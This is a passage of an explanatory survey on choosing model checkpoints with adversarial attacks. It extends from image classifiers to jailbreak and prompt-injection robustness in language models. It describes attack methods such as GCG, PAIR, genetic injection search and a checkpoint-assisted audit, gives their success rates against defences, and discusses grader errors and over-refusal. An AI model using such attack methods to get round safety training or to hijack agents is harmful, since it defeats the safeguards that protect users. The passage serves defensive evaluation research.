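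The risk grows when the candidates differ in design, as with the MeanSparse networks whose robustness AutoAttack overestimated. To guard against it, the developer can keep some attacks out of the selection. Re-testing the candidates with only the two Auto-PGD attacks leaves FAB and Square Attack for the final test, to which the developer can add a transfer attack or, for an unusual design, an adaptive one. If a held-back attack lowers accuracy sharply, the selection was unreliable. The developer should then repeat the selection with that attack included and report the repeat in the paper.

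### What researchers have tried

Several papers use parts of this procedure. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) comes closest to selecting with a strong attack. It used a robust network to teach another one, and found that the teacher's epoch strongly affected the student's robustness. It chose the teacher from epoch 40, which had the best trade-off between clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy, which the paper defines as accuracy after the first two attacks in AutoAttack. For a few models, it also checked that the full suite gave similar results.

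*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes a staged evaluation of a defence with random components. During development, it used the two Auto-PGD attacks for speed and all four AutoAttack attacks for fuller tests, on 128 or 1,024 images. It ran the much slower AutoAttack version for randomised models only at the very end, with no tuning against it. This protects the final result from overfitting to that attack, but the development images came from the test set, so the result could still be overfitted to those images.

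Gowal and colleagues advise validating with attacks stronger than PGD-20, which supports the re-test. Mendes and colleagues' search for training settings is similar to the shortlist, but on a larger scale.

None of these papers compares two-stage selection with PGD-10 alone on the same training runs. There is strong evidence that selecting with PGD-10 can keep a bad checkpoint, and that targeted Auto-PGD exposes most such cases. The shortlist of five, the limit of two per stretch and the second validation set are reasoned advice, but nobody has tested them together. They probably matter most for single-step training and new loss functions, and make little difference to healthy multi-step runs, where selecting with PGD-10 already works well.

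### What a paper must state

For readers to check a selection, the paper has to give:

- the threat model, the size and source of each validation set, and whether the split came before training,
- the loss, steps, step size, restarts and starting point of every attack,
- how often the selection attack ran, how the rule weighs clean accuracy, and how it settles near-ties,
- how many checkpoints, settings and training runs competed,
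- which epoch won, and whether its weights are averaged, and
- the accuracy of the selected and last checkpoints under both the selection and reporting attacks, for every seed.

Pan and Yao provide much of this, including a split made before training, and released their code. But their tables do not list each seed's results, so readers cannot see ELLE's collapsed run directly.

A paper should also state whether it selected checkpoints differently for its own method and the methods it compares against. Addepalli and colleagues reported last-epoch results for their method and used early stopping with PGD-7 for the others. Because they disclosed this, readers can see that the difference probably favoured the other methods, if it favoured any.

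Releasing only the selected checkpoint's weights lets others repeat the final test but not the selection, which also requires the rejected checkpoints from the shortlist and a list of the images in each validation set.

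## Choosing attacks to validate language models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. Developers of large language models also have to choose which checkpoint to keep, but attacks on these models are harder to run and harder to interpret. Most robustness training for language models targets two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the model should refuse to give. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in an email, document or web page, hoping the model will follow them while working for someone else.

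A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attacker can replace a token but cannot change it by 1/255, as they could a pixel value, so PGD does not work directly on text. Text also has no natural perturbation budget, because one added word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a page of added text may leave the request unchanged. The threat model instead has to specify which part of the input the attacker controls and how many attempts they get.

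A language model outputs free-form text, which a program can't check against a right answer as it could a label. A grader, usually another language model, therefore judges whether the attack succeeded. Most models also choose each token partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed the next time.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the grader judges successful, so a lower rate is better for the developer. Suppose a test has $n$ cases, each with its own forbidden request or injected instruction, and the attacker gets $k$ attempts at each. Let $g_{ij}$ be 1 if the grader counts attempt $j$ on case $i$ as a success, and 0 otherwise. Then

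$$\mathrm{ASR@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j\le k}\ g_{ij}.$$

The number of attempts can change which model looks safer. Suppose model A always fails on 10 of 100 cases and never on the rest, while model B fails on every case 10% of the time. Both have an ASR of 10% with one attempt. With 50 attempts, A's ASR is still 10%, but B's rises to about 99.5%.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of a probability that depends on the success criteria, the range of attack goals and the conditions of the attack. Two ASRs are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the test measures them validly. In one experiment with 100 prompts, they varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The average one-attempt ASR stayed mostly flat except at the highest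 temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts changed considerably. A developer should therefore fix the temperature and the number of attempts before comparing checkpoints.

### Five kinds of test

Two papers from the same group show how much the compute varies. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) timed several tests on an H100 graphics processor. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) counted the model runs that two common attacks need.

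| Test | Access | Cost per case | What a low ASR shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Responses only | About 1 second | The model resists these wordings |
| Gradient-guided token search | Weights | 256,000 forward and 500 backward passes for GCG, a standard attack | This search found no text that works |
| Perturbed embeddings | Weights | About 5 seconds | The model resists this search inside the network |
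| Attacks written by another model | Responses only | Up to 60 responses each from the attacker, target and grader for PAIR, a common method | This attacker failed within its number of attempts |
| Human red team | Usually responses only | Hours of skilled work | These people failed in the time they had |

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings vary continuously, so an attacker with the weights can change them gradually, much as PGD changes pixels. The altered embeddings usually do not match any real text, so a successful attack does not prove that a user could cause the same failure.

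*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train on perturbed embeddings because finding text attacks at every training step takes too much computation. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives this approach some theoretical support. It proves, for a simplified model, that larger embedding perturbations in training can lower an upper bound on the error under input attacks. *MixAT* (2025) trains on both text attacks and embedding perturbations. A model trained on perturbed embeddings still needs to be tested with text attacks, because text is what real attackers can send.

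When another model is used to write the attacks, a low ASR may mean only that the attacker refused to write them. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to generate attacks. The developer should count these refusals separately.

Human red teams still find attacks that work, as Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*. But people cannot repeat exactly the same search on dozens of checkpoints, so they are better suited to testing the final candidate.

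### Can a quick test rank checkpoints?

The most direct evidence comes from *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, which compared three quick tests with a combination of six jailbreak attacks on 33 models, using 300 harmful requests. The combination took 1,731 seconds per request, or about 144 hours per model, while sending the requests unchanged took about five minutes.

Ranking models from different families by their robustness to unchanged requests gave almost the same order as ranking them by their robustness to the six attacks, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means the same order). The correlation was 0.90 for perturbed embeddings and 0.79 for a test that supplied the start of the model's answer.

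The same study fine-tuned a Llama 3 model for 1 to 300 steps with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the model's output when a request is unsafe. All three quick tests broadly tracked the result of the six attacks. This supports using the quick tests to check whether training is working, but it is weaker evidence for using them to choose among the last few checkpoints, because the comparison ranged from almost no robustness training to a full run.

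Unchanged requests also succeed so rarely against robust models that a small test may record no successes. If the true success rate is 1%, a test with 50 requests has a 61% chance of recording none, while one with 300 has a 5% chance. The study therefore recommends using more than 50 requests, and notes that tests of more robust models will need more.

Fixed tests work less well once a model has trained on similar attacks. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares two defences against prompt injection on Llama-3.1-8B. The earlier one, Meta-SecAlign, trains on simple injections. The new one changes the training loss and trains on injections that another model refines against the current checkpoint, with 240 attempts per training example.

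| Test | Meta-SecAlign | New defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections, six versions per case | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Genetic search, up to 800 attempts | 89.1% | 12.3% |

The fixed test scores the right model only slightly better than the wrong one, even with 9,160 cases. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points, so the test would rank the wrong model first roughly a quarter of the time. Choosing that model would raise the ASR under genetic search by 77 points.

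Stronger attacks can also give conflicting results. Chen and colleagues tested several fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B with two adaptive attacks. One trains a new attacker model for each target and gives it ten attempts per case. The other is the same genetic search, which repeatedly improves the most successful injections. SecOPD is a separate training method. The strong injections are those saved from the Llama run.

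| Training method and data | Trained attacker, 10 attempts | Genetic search, 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign, simple injections | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| SecOPD, simple injections | 9.0% | 86.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign's loss, strong injections | 6.5% | 60.9% |
| SecOPD, strong injections | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| SecPO, strong injections | 1.8% | 13.3% |

A developer who chose a model using the trained attacker would keep SecOPD with strong injections, but genetic search succeeds against that model 21 percentage points more often than against the SecPO model. The gap between the trained attackers' success rates, 0.4% and 1.8%, is too large to be mostly sampling error on 1,024 cases, though some of it could come from one attacker having trained better than the other. As with image classifiers, selection goes wrong when the attack misses more failures on one candidate than on another.

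### How papers choose their checkpoints

Few papers on robustness training for language models state how they chose a checkpoint, and even fewer let readers compare the attack used to choose it with the attack used to report results. Chen and colleagues trained for one epoch and tested the resulting model with attacks they had not used in training. They say the extensive resources needed for adaptive tests limited how systematically they could study the training settings.

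*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) is more explicit about the checkpoint. It trained a model that handles images and text for 9,000 iterations, using two PGD steps per iteration on the images. It also shows how stopping early affects accuracy with and without an attack. One of its main results uses the checkpoint from iteration 4,500, but the iteration number does not show which validation attack would have selected that checkpoint.

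*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained a model to write attacks and selected the checkpoint with the highest mean attack success rate (ASR) on validation data. That checkpoint reached 85% ASR on the kinds of goal it had trained on and 29% on new kinds. A defended model could show a similar gap if its validation cases resemble its training data too closely.

### What a better-informed attacker found

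Yang and colleagues audited SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, which earlier tests had found highly robust to GCG. Their auditor also had the checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, which an outside attacker would not normally have, and used them to give GCG better starting points. The table shows the ASR on 50 cases per model:

| Defended model | Standard GCG | Standard GCG, as many steps as the audit | Audit |
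|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

Extra steps helped the standard attack very little, so the low rates came mainly from the search getting stuck, not from a lack of text that could fool the models.

The audit also removes the apparent differences between the three models. Under standard GCG, the Llama model looks 26 points safer than the Qwen model. Under the audit, it looks 4 points worse, a difference too small to mean much with 50 cases. But standard GCG did rank two defences correctly. On all three models, both standard GCG and the audit succeeded more often against StruQ, an older defence, than against SecAlign. A developer using standard GCG to choose between the two would have picked the safer defence but badly overestimated its safety.

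Attackers with less information can exploit the same weaknesses. The auditors optimised text on one defended Llama model, then used it against a separately released one without access to that model's weights or checkpoints. It succeeded 63.9% of the time, while text from standard GCG never succeeded. Transfer depended on the models being similar, however, and attacks developed on the Mistral and Qwen models failed.

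A low ASR under a standard attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is secure. The audit is too slow to run on every checkpoint, since each case took about 3,000 steps, or two and a half hours on one GPU, with the settings used on the Llama model. It is more practical for the final candidate, and it gives developers another reason to save their checkpoints.

### Mistakes by the grader

Anyone can run an image classifier on an altered image to confirm that an attack succeeded. But the grader that judges attacks on a language model may count a harmless response as a success, so the measured attack success rate (ASR) can be too high as well as too low.

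Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. A perfectly robust model would still appear to fail on 55% of cases after 800 attempts at each.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this problem with 6,642 human-labelled responses to jailbreaks. Four published graders did only slightly better than chance on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. People labelled only responses that another grader had already flagged, which left out easy refusals, so the graders would do better on ordinary output. But flagged responses determine the attack success rate, and by the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful.

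The paper corrects an attack success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision, the share of responses flagged as harmful that actually are. In one comparison, an attack that relies on many random variations had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Precision has to be measured with human labels, ideally on responses from the checkpoints being compared, because the graders' accuracy varied with both the attack and the target model.

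A checkpoint can also seem safer because of its style. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that apologetic wording alone could shift graders' preferences by up to 98%. Using several graders reduced such effects but did not remove them. According to *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a grader's instructions also affect its judgments, so the instructions should stay the same for every checkpoint.

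Grading is easier when each case has a specific, checkable goal. In the *SecPO* tests, each injected instruction is meant to make a particular word appear in the response. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 responses by hand and found that searching for the word gave 67 false alarms, often because the match was part of a longer word. Their rule also required nine votes from three language models to agree, and made no mistakes on the same responses.

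### Small tests and unnecessary refusals

Many safety tests have too few cases to separate similar checkpoints. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 42% to 58%, and *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* cites published evaluations with as few as 40 cases. Using the same cases for every checkpoint makes differences easier to detect, as it does with images. Repeating each case with several random seeds shows how much of a difference between checkpoints comes from sampling the output, but it cannot make up for a narrow set of requests.

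Details of the setup can affect ASR as much as the choice of model. In the same paper, GCG's ASR against one Llama model ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of prompt format, token filtering and numerical precision. Removing the system message, which gives the model its general instructions, lowered the ASR to 47%. According to the paper, a model also looks more robust when its training and test prompts come from the same dataset.

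Selecting checkpoints by ASR alone favours excessive refusal, because a model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but no practical use. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) reports that defences with high rejection rates also systematically rejected safe inputs. The developer should measure the success rate on harmless tasks at every checkpoint and set a minimum for it in advance, as with clean accuracy. These tests need only one response per request, so they can include many requests.

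Small differences on harmless tasks need the same caution. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of the tasks in AgentDyn, a test of models that use tools, and attribute much of its shortfall to excessive refusals. An undefended Qwen model completed 71.7%, only one more of the test's 60 tasks than Opus. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, or eight more tasks than Opus.

### What carries over from image classifiers

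The case for using different attacks in training, selection and reporting, and for selecting checkpoints in two stages, is at least as strong for language models. A developer can first run several hundred fixed prompts and a test of harmless tasks on every checkpoint, then run an adaptive attack on a shortlist. The shortlist should not depend on tiny differences in the fixed test, since those may be noise.

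The second stage can be affordable. Chen and colleagues released a version of their genetic search that costs less than $200 to run on 80 tool-use cases, with up to 800 attempts per case. Testing five checkpoints would therefore cost less than $1,000. However, at an attack success rate of 10%, 80 cases give a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, so comparing checkpoints with similar rates would need more cases. The final test should use a different kind of attack and new cases, and people should check a sample of the grader's decisions.

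Other lessons from image classifiers remain untested on language models. There is little evidence on whether language models also lose robustness late in training, and single-epoch runs give them less opportunity to memorise the training attacks. It is also unclear whether averaging weights helps, or whether a sudden fall in ASR can signal the kind of collapse seen in single-step training. Answering these questions would require running the same strong text attack on many checkpoints from one training run and publishing every result.
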